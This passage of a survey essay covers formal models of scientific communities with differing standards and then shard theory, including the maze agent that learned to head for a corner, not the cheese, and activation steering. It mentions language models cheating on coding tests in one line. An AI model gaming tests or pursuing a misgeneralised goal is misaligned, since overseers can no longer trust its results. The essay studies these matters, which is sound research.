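The assumption of shared observations held for ulcers, because anyone with an endoscope could check for one. It held less well for the bacteria, which researchers could miss if they used the wrong stain. Everyone who saw Palmer's result could understand it, but it was wrong, so researchers who can read a neighbour's results can still be misled by his mistakes.

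Supporters of the two theories judged treatments similarly enough for the trials to change minds, even though a treatment could do well on healing and badly on relapse. Drug companies may have had a different payoff, because a company that sells a drug for continuous use has less to gain from a two-week cure. Marshall suspected that their financial interests delayed the acceptance of his discovery.

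Feedback also came quickly enough for researchers to change what they worked on next. The 1988 trial gave results on healing after 10 weeks and on relapse after 62. The delay in earlier decades came from a shortage of trials, since a trial of antibiotics would not have taken much longer in 1958.

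## Models in which scientists judge by different standards

The ulcer trials changed minds because acid researchers and bacterial researchers both counted a returned ulcer as a failure. Most models of science assume that every community shares standards in this way. Some philosophers have criticised this assumption, and a few modellers have studied what happens without it.

### Critics of the shared objective

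Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor*, finds the same design in models by Zollman, by Weisberg and Muldoon, and by Philip Kitcher, the philosopher who started this line of work in 1990. The modeller fixes one objective for the whole community, such as finding the structure of a molecule, scores each method by how well it serves that objective, and asks how many scientists should work on each.

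Bedessem doubts that real research has a single objective. Suppose researchers want a treatment for a new bacterial disease, and can look for an antibiotic or for one of two vaccines. The vaccines look less promising because nobody has a good technique for extracting proteins from the bacterium. If the modeller lists only the three treatments as options, most researchers should work on the antibiotic. But a better extraction technique would help with both vaccines and with work in immunology and biochemistry, so it might beat the antibiotic if the modeller listed it too. The best division of labour therefore depends on which options and objectives the modeller counts.

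He also thinks some subjects have no best approach. Geneticists, neurobiologists and researchers who study social environments all try to explain human behaviour, and each group may have found some of its causes. Their approaches would then be parts of one explanation, and ranking them by efficiency would make little sense. This seems right for explanations, but not always for practical results. Some ulcer doctors thought several causes worked together, and they could still compare two treatments by how many patients relapsed.

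Politi (2021) objects in *Formal models of the scientific community and the value-ladenness of science* that the scientists in these models have no moral or social values. In one example, agricultural scientists want to produce more food in poor countries, and can either develop genetically modified crops or improve the way people farm the local land. Everyone agrees that the modified crops are more likely to work. In Kitcher's model, a minority would still choose the farming project, because fewer rivals would be competing for the credit. Some real scientists might choose it because they fear the new crops will damage the land, while others might choose the crops because people need food soon. Because they disagree about which risks matter most, they may divide themselves between the projects quite differently from Kitcher's scientists.

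Politi is unsure whether modellers can put such values into a simulation. He cites the developers of one simulation with moral agents, who thought utilitarianism was the only ethical theory they could use, because it gave them outcomes to measure. But a modeller who only wants to know how different standards affect a community can give each scientist a separate set of scores without specifying the standards behind them.

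### Standards that compete for followers

De Langhe (2010), in *Models in science*, argues that scientists with different standards can't always agree on how to judge a model by saying what it is for. One of his cases is the Historikerstreit, a dispute among West German historians in the 1980s about how to understand the Nazi past. He concludes that when the sides in a debate match the participants' political views, they are arguing partly about what a good account should achieve.

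In *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, De Langhe and the economist Matthias Greiff (2010) model a field where several standards compete. Kitcher's scientists spread themselves over several methods because they are competing for a prize, and a crowded method gives each of them a smaller chance of winning it. De Langhe and Greiff point out that a prize needs a standard, which Kitcher left out. The standard determines which problems matter, what counts as a solution and how much a solution is worth. If there are several standards, the size of each standard's prize depends on how many people hold it. Scientists who share a standard still compete with one another, but they all gain when more people join them.

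De Langhe and Greiff compare this with video formats. When VHS competed with Betamax, each new owner of a VHS player made the format more useful to the others, because it gave film companies another reason to release films on it. Someone who switched formats had to pay for new equipment. Likewise, a scientist who changes to a different standard has to learn new techniques and problems and get to know new colleagues.

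In their model, a field has several clusters, each with a core of shared concepts and assumptions. In every period, each scientist contributes to one cluster, which she chooses by giving each cluster a score:

score = her own preference for the cluster + c × the cluster's share of the field's output

Each scientist's preferences are random numbers between 0 and 1. Output is roughly the number of past contributions, with older ones counting less. The number c measures how much scientists care about a cluster's size, and it is the same for all of them.

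Suppose a scientist has a preference of 0.9 for cluster A and 0.5 for cluster B, but A has 10% of the output and B has 90%. If c is 0.25, A scores 0.925 and B scores 0.725, so she works in A. If c is 0.75, A scores 0.975 and B scores 1.175, so she works in B despite preferring A's ideas.

If c is 0, everyone works in their favourite cluster and the clusters stay about the same size. With a higher c, the cluster that starts out largest attracts more people and grows further. If c is 1 or more, one cluster ends up with everyone. Nobody leaves after that, because a cluster with all the output gets a bonus of at least 1, and no one's preference for another cluster can exceed 1.

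De Langhe and Greiff then let scientists die and be replaced by younger ones, who have new preferences and make their first contribution to a randomly chosen cluster, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen. If c is below 1, a consensus now forms and later dissolves. In a typical run with 1,000 scientists, five clusters and c at 0.75, the largest cluster peaked at more than 40% of the scientists around period 100, then lost its lead. The consensus can dissolve because, with these settings, about one newcomer in ten would like some other cluster enough to leave even if one cluster had all the output. If c is 1 or more, no newcomer would leave, and the field stays locked in permanently.

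In another version, each time a scientist contributes to a cluster, her preference for it moves towards a fixed ceiling, because she has learned its methods and built her reputation there. This hardening of positions slows lock-in. With c at 1 and 500 scientists, one cluster took over after an average of 66 periods without hardening, 392 with a ceiling of 1, and between about 495 and 520 with higher ceilings.

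In Zollman's simulations, stubborn scientists could help because they kept testing a method that others had given up too early. In this model they only delay the outcome, because no scientist tests anything. Scientists see how much work a cluster has produced but never learn whether the work is good. The paper calls the model "agnostic" about the value of the clusters and assumes that all contributions are of equal quality.

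A cluster's dominance in this model therefore shows only that many people adopted it. In a bandit model, a method that everyone uses has at least survived some trials, although the trials may have misled people. A researcher who sees that most of her field works one way would need to know which process produced the majority before treating it as evidence. In real fields, the process is probably a mixture of the two. Scientists' preferences are not random, and if they come partly from good evidence, the larger cluster will more often be the better one.

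De Langhe and Greiff conclude that a field left to itself will miss the best distribution of effort, and that institutions should make it easier to move between clusters, for instance by teaching students the history of rival approaches. The advice may be good, but the model alone is not enough to support it. The model doesn't measure which distribution is best, so the case against lock-in depends on the common view that complete specialisation is bad for knowledge.

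They also assume that the clusters are completely incompatible, so a scientist in one gets no benefit from work done in another. A footnote suggests a version with "gateways" between clusters, like adaptors between two makes of computer. A more recent model is mainly about whether people with different standards can use each other's work.

### Approaches that each scientist scores for herself

Michelini and Osorio represent a research approach as a string of choices with two options each. For example, a gardener growing tomatoes might choose whether to sow early, whether to feed the plants and whether to prune them. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the string 101 means that she sows early, doesn't feed the plants but does prune them. The main simulations use ten choices, which gives 1,024 possible approaches.

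Every choice in the string gets a score between 0 and 1, and the score of the approach is the average. The score of each choice also depends on K other choices. For example, pruning may be good for well-fed plants and bad for hungry ones. When K is high, changing a single choice can change the score of the whole approach a lot, so the landscape is rugged and agents easily get stuck on low peaks.

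Michelini and Osorio add a diversity coefficient, d, to this ordinary landscape model. It is the probability that the value of a given choice, in a given combination with the others, is controversial. If the value isn't controversial, every agent gives it the same score. If it is, the computer draws between two and r different scores, with r set to 5 in the main simulations, and gives each agent one at random. Agents therefore fall into a few camps on each controversial point, and two who agree on one point may disagree on another. When d is 0.3, two agents give different scores to about two of the ten choices in any approach. Michelini and Osorio think a d above 0.7 is unlikely in real science, because scientists usually share a minimum core of standards.

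In each step of a simulation, every agent first changes one choice in her approach and keeps the change if the new approach scores higher by her own standard. The agents then tell their neighbours about approaches, and each switches to the best one she has heard of if she scores it above her own. Under partial sharing, an agent reports only the approach she currently uses. Under total sharing, she also reports the one she has just tried, even if she rejected it.

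In an example with three choices, Iris and Jonas both start at 000. If they have the same standard, they both move to 010, a peak, and stay there. If they have different standards, Jonas may still go to 010 while Iris goes through 001 or 100 to 101 and ends at 111. In that case they explore more of the possibilities between them, but neither wants to use what the other has chosen.

Now suppose Jonas starts at 011. He tries 111, doesn't like it, and moves to 010. If he reports only the approach he uses, Iris hears about 010, which is no good to her. If he also reports his failed attempt, she hears about 111, which is the best approach by her standard. Michelini and Osorio call it proxy serendipity when someone finds something useless to him but valuable to someone else.

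Iris also has to hear about 111 directly. If she is linked to Jonas only through Karin, and Karin has no use for 111 either, Karin won't adopt it or pass it on. A neighbour with different preferences can break the chain in Bala and Goyal's proof in the same way. In a community with one standard, the indirect link would not matter, because Karin would adopt and report any approach that Iris would want.

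### Success by one's own standard or by one standard

When the agents have the same standard, a community connected in a cycle does better in the end than a fully connected one, as in Zollman's simulations. Partial and total sharing give nearly the same results, because no agent wants an approach that another has rejected.

When agents have different standards, Michelini and Osorio score the community by averaging how well each agent's approach does by her own standard. They ran 500 simulations of 150 steps for each setting, with 30 agents in the main version. Diverse communities did best when all agents were linked to each other and shared everything they explored. From about d = 0.3, they did better than a community with a single standard, even one arranged in a cycle, the best arrangement for such a community.

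Agents with different standards do better because they keep climbing in different directions and pass on what they see. Agents with one standard tend to climb the same hills, and once they have all moved to one peak they have few new places to look. Judging by different standards does not in itself raise scores, because each agent's scores are random numbers from the same range whether or not other agents have the same scores. An agent searching alone would therefore do equally well on average in either kind of community. The results of diverse communities also varied less from run to run, because they depended less on where members happened to start.

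The advantage of diverse communities has limits. In roughly the first 30 to 40 steps, communities with one standard did much better, because they agreed on the best approach so far and all moved to it. With d at 0.3, the diverse community did worse than a cycle of agents with one standard when each controversial point had only two possible opinions, and better when it could have up to ten. More complex problems favoured diverse communities, because agents with one standard then got stuck on the same low peaks.

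Diversity became a handicap when communication was poor. Agents who were arranged in a cycle and reported only the approaches they used could not benefit from the extra exploration, and adding more agents hardly helped. This suggests nearly the opposite of Zollman's advice, which was to limit communication because people who share a standard may agree too soon. When people have many standards, they may never hear about the results that would help them.

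Michelini and Osorio then picked one agent at random, treated her standard as the correct one, and scored everybody by it, while the agents still chose by their own standards. Under this measure, diverse communities never did better than communities with a single standard, and they did worse as d increased. Diverse communities still did better with full communication than without it.

The right measure depends on the purpose of the research. Two climate scientists modelling different regions can both succeed with different models, so averaging their satisfaction makes sense. Ulcer patients wanted to get well, whatever their doctors thought a good treatment was, so recovery was the only standard needed. A funder who wants one particular outcome is in much the same position, and should not expect to do better on average by supporting groups that judge their work by other standards.

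Such a funder could still benefit from diversity, however, even though the average falls. The agent whose standard counts as correct is a random member of the community, so she does as well by that standard as the average member does by her own. In a diverse community with d above about 0.3 and full communication, that is better than the members of a single-standard community do. The average falls because the others have settled on approaches that suit them and not her. A funder who could recognise her approach as the best one, and pay everyone else to adopt it, would get the benefit of the wider search, but he would need to be able to score every group's results by his own standard.

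### Knowing what an approach is worth

In this model, every agent who hears about an approach immediately learns its score by her own standard, without effort or error. In a fully connected community of 30 with total sharing, each agent may hear about as many as 58 approaches in a step, and she scores them all.

Real researchers can't tell from a report alone how well an approach meets their own standards. A gardener who hears that her neighbour tried early sowing with heavy feeding and disliked the result knows what he did, but not whether she would have liked the tomatoes. She would have to taste one or grow some herself. In a bandit model, the whole difficulty is finding out what an option is worth, which takes many trials. If scoring a reported approach took as much work as trying a new one, an agent would gain little from a long list of other people's failures, although the list might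 still suggest places to look.

Michelini and Osorio drop one of the four conditions, shared scoring, and keep the others. The agents all choose from the same set of approaches, they understand every report perfectly, and the reports arrive while the agents can still switch. The simulations show that a community can do without shared scoring if the other conditions hold this completely. They don't cover groups that work on different problems or can't read each other's results.

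Michelini and Osorio acknowledge part of this. They say that the model explores logical possibilities and does not explain real episodes. It assumes that scientists with different standards understand one another, which they warn may not be true. It also assumes that every standard is legitimate, whereas some real ones may reflect financial interests. They plan to relax both assumptions in later work.

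Total sharing is also demanding, because writing up an approach takes time and scientists get little credit for reporting failures. As a result, many failed studies go unpublished. Michelini and Osorio compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all reported their failures but each does better by not reporting their own. One remedy they discuss is to reward scientists for contributing to other people's successes.

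People have sometimes used work from a group whose standards they rejected. Michelini and Osorio mention Antoine Lavoisier, who developed the oxygen theory partly from experimental results that supporters of phlogiston had obtained. He needed to know what they had done and what had happened, but he did not need their opinion of the results.

### Neighbours with different preferences

Economists have studied the same problem with simpler agents, but disagree about whether differing preferences help. The answer seems to depend on what the agents can see of each other and how well connected they are.

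In the models discussed so far, agents see either results or whole approaches. If they see only each other's choices, differing preferences make those choices harder to interpret. Someone who sees a neighbour walk past one restaurant to eat at another can infer that the second is better if they like the same food. If their tastes differ, the neighbour may just prefer the kind of food it serves. Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, study people who choose one after another. They find that when people have few connections, diverse preferences harm learning, and a tendency for neighbours to have similar preferences can help a great deal.

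Cunha and Monte (2023), in *Diversity Fosters Learning in Environments with Experimentation and Social Learning*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They model people who choose repeatedly between two options, learning from their own trials and from watching others. If the people have the same preferences, they may all stop experimenting too soon, as Zollman's scientists do. If their preferences are diverse, they learn everything there is to learn in the limit. A likely reason is that someone always likes the neglected option enough to keep trying it. But the result concerns what happens eventually, and Michelini and Osorio's diverse communities were slow to catch up.

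Bala and Goyal give two explanations for lasting diversity. When two technologies or theories coexist for a long time, their users may want different things, or they may want the same thing but hear too little from the other side. An outsider who sees only the division can't tell which explanation applies. Better communication could end a division of the second kind but would not remove the reason for the first.

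### When results are only roughly comparable

Two groups whose standards are similar but not the same have to decide how much weight to give each other's results. *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical answer for bandit problems. In one of its examples, a group of robots provides memory games and other training to people with dementia. Each robot has to learn which activities suit the person it works with, and people's preferences are similar but not identical.

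In their version of the problem, several players choose repeatedly from the same options and see all of each other's results. The average reward from an option can differ between any two players by at most a number ε (epsilon). If ε is 0, each option has the same average reward for every player, as in Zollman's model. If ε is 1, its largest possible value, a player may learn nothing about her own rewards from a neighbour's results.

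If the players know ε, they can use it to decide how far to trust each other. For each option, a player combines the average of her own results with the average of everybody else's. Her estimate is

λ × her own average + (1 − λ) × the others' average

where λ is between 0 and 1. Two things can make this estimate wrong. One is chance, which matters less as the number of trials grows. The other is that the neighbours' rewards may really be different from hers, which can shift the estimate by up to (1 − λ)ε however many trials they have done. She chooses the λ that makes the total margin of error as small as possible. A player who has hardly tried an option gives a lot of weight to the others' results. As her own trials accumulate, she relies more on them, because they are free of the second kind of error.

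The player then adds each estimate's margin of error to the estimate and picks the option with the highest total. An option she knows little about has a wide margin, so she will sometimes try it even if its estimate is slightly lower. Unlike Zollman's scientists, these players explore on purpose.

Wang and colleagues measure regret, which is the reward players lose by not always choosing their best option. Pooling results reduces the regret from clearly bad options, meaning those that fall short of the best one by more than 5ε for at least one player. A gap that large guarantees that the option is bad for every player. Suppose that a tomato variety's success rate differs between gardeners' plots by at most ε = 0.02, and that on one plot the best variety crops well 60% of the time and another 45% of the time. The difference is 0.15, which is more than 5ε = 0.10. On any other plot, the first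 variety must succeed at least 58% of the time and the second at most 47%, so the second can't be the best choice for anyone. The gardeners can pool their records and drop it.

If every option but one is bad in this sense, pooling cuts the total regret by nearly a factor of the number of players. Twenty gardeners together would lose roughly as much as one gardener working alone. Even in unfavourable cases, players who use this method do no worse than they would alone, apart from a constant factor.

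Pooling can't help much, however, when the difference between the options is far smaller than the possible difference between players. Suppose one variety succeeds 50.5% of the time and the other 50%, on every plot, while the gardeners know only that each variety's success rate differs by at most 2 percentage points between plots. The second variety might, as far as each gardener knows, be slightly better on her own plot, so she has to try it many times herself. Wang and colleagues prove that any method that works reliably across all the cases the gardeners can't rule out will have about as much regret here as if they had never shared their results.

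Groups with different standards therefore have the most trouble choosing between methods that are nearly equal. More data helps people who share the same payoff, but when standards differ, data from other groups stop helping once the gap between the methods is small compared with the possible difference between the standards.

This all assumes that the players know ε. Wang and colleagues prove that if they don't, no method can both work reliably in every case and gain much from pooling in the favourable ones. They offer a compromise that does better in easy cases but gives up some protection in hard ones. *Thompson Sampling for Robust Transfer in Multi-Task Bandits* (2022), which continues this work, sums up the result for unknown ε as "not much can be done" and studies the case where ε is known.

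Scientists with rival standards rarely know how much their verdicts could differ. They could find a bound on the difference by having both sides score the same set of results. Each side could then tell which of the other's conclusions it could safely use. A group that trailed by more than the bound on the other side's standard would have reason to worry even on its own. If the gap were smaller, each side would still have to do its own tests.

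## Shard theory and the evidence its proponents accept

People with different standards can use each other's results if both sides can score them. Shard theory, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's account of where a learner's values come from, has at least one set of results that outsiders can score, from a study of an artificial mouse that looks for cheese in mazes.

### What reward does to a learner

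In reinforcement learning, a program gives an AI system (the agent) a number called the reward when the agent does what its designers want. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Turner and Pope argue that this strengthens the computations inside the agent that led to the reward.

They think something similar happens in people. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile and the reward centre in her brain becomes active. Her brain then credits the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become stronger and start to occur in similar situations.

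After many such events she has a lasting tendency to seek her friend's company, which affects her choices on a free evening but probably not while she is doing her tax return. Turner and Pope call a tendency like this a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that comes from past reinforcement and is active only in certain situations. They hold that a person's values are made up of her shards. When several shards are active at once, they compete to influence her decision, each favoring the kind of plan that led to its reinforcement.

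The podcast AXRP (2023), in an interview with Pope, describes shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. People are the only learners known to have acquired human values, so Turner and Pope think anyone trying to produce those values in a machine should study how people came to have them. The overview *Shard Theory* calls it a research programme that makes predictions about AI systems and people.

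### How training could produce two shards

Suppose a designer trains an artificial mouse to find cheese and always puts the cheese near the top-right corner of the maze.

The mouse has two tendencies. One is to head for the corner, and its strength is k wherever the mouse is. The other is to head for the cheese, and its strength is c × n, where n is close to 0 if the cheese is far away and 1 if it is right next to the mouse. At a fork, each path's score is the sum of the tendencies that favour it. The mouse goes right with probability

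1 / (1 + e^−(right score − left score))

Both k and c start at 0, so the mouse chooses at random. At one fork, the corner and the cheese are both to the right, and the cheese is very close. The mouse happens to go right and gets a reward. Under REINFORCE, a simple training rule, each tendency that favoured the chosen path gains strength in proportion to how active it was and how unlikely the choice was. If the reward and learning rate are both 1, k and c each rise by 0.5, and the mouse now has a 73% chance of going right at this fork.

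The designer cared only about the cheese, but the corner tendency got as much credit as the cheese tendency. Earlier in the journey it gets more, because the reward at the end also reinforces the moves that led there. Where n is 0.2, the corner tendency gains five times as much as the cheese tendency. In the last few squares the two can conflict, since the cheese may be to the left and the corner to the right. A rewarded move to the left then strengthens the cheese tendency, c, and weakens the corner tendency, k.

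Suppose training ends with k, the mouse's pull toward the corner, at 2 and c, its pull toward cheese, at 3, and the designer then starts putting the cheese anywhere in the maze. At a new fork, the cheese is to the left and the corner is to the right. Right scores 2, and left scores 3 times n, the nearness of the cheese. If the cheese is very close, left scores about 3 and the mouse goes left 73% of the time. If n is 0.2, left scores 0.6 and the mouse goes left 20% of the time. In shard theory's terms, the mouse has a cheese shard and a corner shard, and the situation determines which has more influence.

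### Why reward need not be the goal

Neither of the mouse's tendencies is about reward. Turner generalises this point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred the reward without the pizza. Turner strongly disagrees with people who expect very capable trained agents to be reward optimizers.

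His argument depends on the reward arriving after the agent acts. The training algorithm then uses the reward to strengthen whatever the agent was computing. An agent would come to pursue reward for its own sake only if it had already been aiming at reward and that aim had led to reward in training. If it got its rewards by pursuing pizza, training will mostly have strengthened its pursuit of pizza.

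Turner doesn't deny that the training algorithm selects for behaviour that brings more reward. His claim is about what the trained agent pursues. An agent could stumble on a way of getting reward directly, and training would reinforce that too. But an agent that already has other aims may never try it, just as people can refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful.

In September 2023, Turner added a note to the essay saying that it is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world for planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, describes a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess by searching ahead for moves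 that it predicts will lead to a win, which earns it a reward.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of algorithm will produce the most capable agents. If those agents plan by predicting reward, we can learn little about them from the essay. We may not learn much about people from it either, since they also plan ahead, even though shard theory started as a theory of people. Turner still defends the essay and regards language models' cheating on coding tests as a separate phenomenon.

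### The maze study

Turner's team tested these ideas on a maze-solving network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal. Langosco's team rewarded the agent for reaching cheese placed at random within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner, and trained it on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps. The agent reliably found the cheese in these mazes, but when the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner instead.

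In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked at where the agent went in new mazes. They kept only mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, and dropped those with cheese in the area where it was placed during training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

They then tried to predict from the layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "yes".

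| Distances in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from the cheese to the corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner, even though reaching it still required a detour. This fits shard theory well, because the mouse had always found cheese near the corner in training, and a shard should be most active in situations like those that produced it.

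Straight-line distance is a more specific test. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese soon would respond to the number of steps to it and ignore how close it was through a wall. Before the project began, Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment, which was to check whether straight-line distance also mattered.

The evidence that straight-line distance matters is fairly weak. Dropping it reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and Mini and colleagues acknowledged that including it didn't help in some of the analyses of a second batch of mazes. They also analysed 13 networks that Langosco's group had trained with corner areas of different sizes. The cheese's distance from the corner and the number of steps both had the expected effect in all 13. The estimated effect of straight-line distance was zero in three networks and the opposite of what was expected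 in one, although each analysis used only about 550 mazes.

The team's first write-up, a forum post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner. They expected the agent to be less likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner, but found the opposite. They wrote that this confused them, and later concluded that it was a statistical artefact. They also admitted that they had expected two goals from the start and had treated mazes where the agent went to neither place as exceptions. They now think the agent's goals are richer than reaching the cheese and the corner.

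### Looking inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether the network contains anything like a shard, so Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through it. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. When they moved the cheese around the maze, they saw high activations move with it in 11 of the channels.

To test whether these channels passed on anything besides the location of the cheese, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also something else. The average change in the agent's probabilities for each move was 0.88% when the cheese was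 in the same place and 1.26% when it was not, a smaller difference than Turner expected.

Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored this effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the target. Averaged over all the squares in 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

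On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has only about a 1% chance of making no wrong move, and 0.695 means a chance of under 3%. The mouse can recover from a wrong move, so it will reach the target more often than that. But editing always worked less well than putting real cheese on the target square, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking parts they hadn't found.

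### What other people predicted

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers to predict his team's results before they were published, and promised to publish them whether or not they were impressive. Several readers answered, including one who had already talked to the team. The table compares some of their answers with what the team reported.

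| Prediction | Probability that readers gave it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that the agent has at least two sub-policies, one roughly for cheese and one for the corner | 60% to 85% | Roughly true, though its goals were richer than this |
| The agent has several goals that depend on the situation | 15%, 20% and 60% | The team concluded that it does |
| The agent has a single goal that it plans for | 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80% | The team concluded that it does not |
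| In at least 75% of mazes, editing 0.01% of activations or fewer can easily send the agent to a range of places | 1% to 40% | One edit (0.003% of the layer) often works, but the team gave no figure for this test |

One reader gave a 75% chance that the team would find no easy way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. Turner later guessed that the edits succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, so the reader was probably half right. Another reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese nearer the corner, and this turned out to be the strongest effect.

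Readers mostly predicted the network's behaviour well but underestimated how easy it would be to steer. Their answers on goals are harder to score. Everyone who gave a figure thought the team would probably find two sub-policies, but most thought "several goals" was unlikely, although the two descriptions are very similar. "Several goals" was an alternative to "something else weirder", to which one reader gave 99%. For the probability of several goals, that reader wrote only that it depended on the definition. The first question is also worded so that Turner's team judges its own result.

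Another reader suggested that forecasters also write down what they would expect if a particular assumption were false. Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails can blame whichever assumption they care about least. Writing this down would have made the study a better test of shard theory, because many of the questions were posed without specifying which answer would count against the theory.

### From cheese to steering language models

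The study's most influential result was a technique for changing the network's behavior by changing its activations. Turner's team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If a layer had only two activations, and they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the difference would be (1, 1). When the team subtracted this difference, which they called the cheese vector, from the network's activations throughout the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

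Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. In contrast, adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the mouse from seeing cheese in one part of the maze. Adding it would then do nothing to a mouse that can already see the cheese. The cheese vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which fits his explanation.

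Turner and colleagues conjectured that similar vectors could change important properties of other AI systems without retraining them. Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly change what a language model values. He lowered this to 35% when some other vectors failed in the maze, and then raised it to 65%. His team published work on steering the language model GPT-2-XL in May 2023, and other researchers have since steered larger models. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that was artificially obsessed with the bridge, Turner claimed credit for predicting how important this kind of steering would be.

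Turner deserves some of that credit, but steering vectors were not new. Researchers had used them in 2022 to change the style of sentences, and he says that earlier work on a "truth vector" inspired the cheese vector. He also says he wouldn't have tried the project without shard theory. That is a good argument for the theory as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. Someone who thinks the mouse has one complicated goal can use the same vector and expect the same effect.

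### Objections to the theory

Many critics complain that nobody has precisely defined a shard. They ask, for example, how many neurons make up a shard and whether the same neurons can move from one shard to another. Turner agrees that the theory needs more precision and says he started the maze project for this reason. He now thinks he is closer to defining shards in terms of a network's mechanisms.

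The argument about channel 55 shows why a definition matters. Turner's team called the channel part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked whether it just encodes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves. Turner replied that any motivation has to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. Grietzer added that different channels seem to start cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Both gave reasonable replies, but neither said what experimental result would show that a channel encodes a belief rather than part of a shard.

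A simpler theory might also explain the mouse's behaviour. Turner's team considered a mouse that gets some value from being near the corner, gets more from cheese, prefers to get value sooner and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Such a mouse would have one fixed goal but would still tend to ignore cheese far from the corner. The team doubted that this theory would match the data in detail. Turner also argues that the better theory is the one that made the results more likely in advance, and that fitting the data afterwards isn't enough.

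He has a better case against a cruder view, that training reliably produces agents whose goals would earn the most reward in training. The mouse learned to go to the corner even though the cheese was often a few squares away, so going there wasn't the goal that would have earned the most reward. A commenter doubted that anyone holds the cruder view.

Other critics think the network was too weak for us to learn much from it about capable agents. One expected stronger agents to behave more like planners with a single goal, and offered a bet on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. He gave even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90% of the time after the same training. Turner replied that the experiment would be interesting but wouldn't be much evidence for or against shard theory as applied to language models. That may be fair, since language models are very different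 systems, but then the maze result should count equally little in the theory's favour.

Critics have also questioned whether shard theory describes people accurately. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares it with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles known forms of learning such as conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make the brain's learning of values less local. Other readers object that the true parts of the theory are mostly old ideas under new names, which makes it hard for alignment researchers and neuroscientists to find each other's work. Supporters can reply that agreement with older research makes the theory more likely to be right, but it also means that shard theory's successes often support other theories too.

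Independent work on shards has continued on a small scale. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) reports more experiments on a maze agent. Every layer of the network encoded whether there was cheese, but the cheese affected the agent's behaviour only in certain parts of the maze. Turner and Pope would expect this kind of context dependence. But a single mechanism could also depend on where the agent is, so the result doesn't settle whether the network contains separate shards.

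### What an outsider could learn

An outsider shares a problem with Turner's team if she wants to know what a trained agent will do in situations it didn't meet in training. Many alignment researchers want to know this. The maze study is much less useful to her if she is asking what an agent should value.

The observations are easy to share because Mini and colleagues published their code and data, and anybody can check whether a mouse reached the cheese without knowing what a shard is. Someone who used only the team's summaries would have to take more on trust, because in them the team already calls the 11 channels "cheese-tracking" and describes the edits as acting on "motivation".

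Scoring is harder. An engineer who wants a mouse that finds cheese would count the 28.6% of mazes where it didn't as failures. Turner counts the mixture of successes and failures as support for his theory, because it shows that the mouse has more than one goal. They can agree on every number and still draw different conclusions. The engineer can easily rescore the data by her own standard, but she can't rescore a verdict such as "we found shards", because there is no agreed test for whether a shard is present.

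Maze experiments give results quickly. Turner's team used an existing network, and the cheese vector was the first edit they tried. An outsider could repeat the study, or run it on a stronger agent, in time to change her own plans. But Turner and Pope's larger claims are about agents far more capable than the mouse, and maze results can guide her choices about those agents only if she and Turner agree beforehand on how much such results should count.

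## Natural abstractions and the evidence its proponents accept

Turner's team described 11 channels in the mouse's network as tracking cheese, which assumes that the network has something like our concept of cheese. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect that it does.

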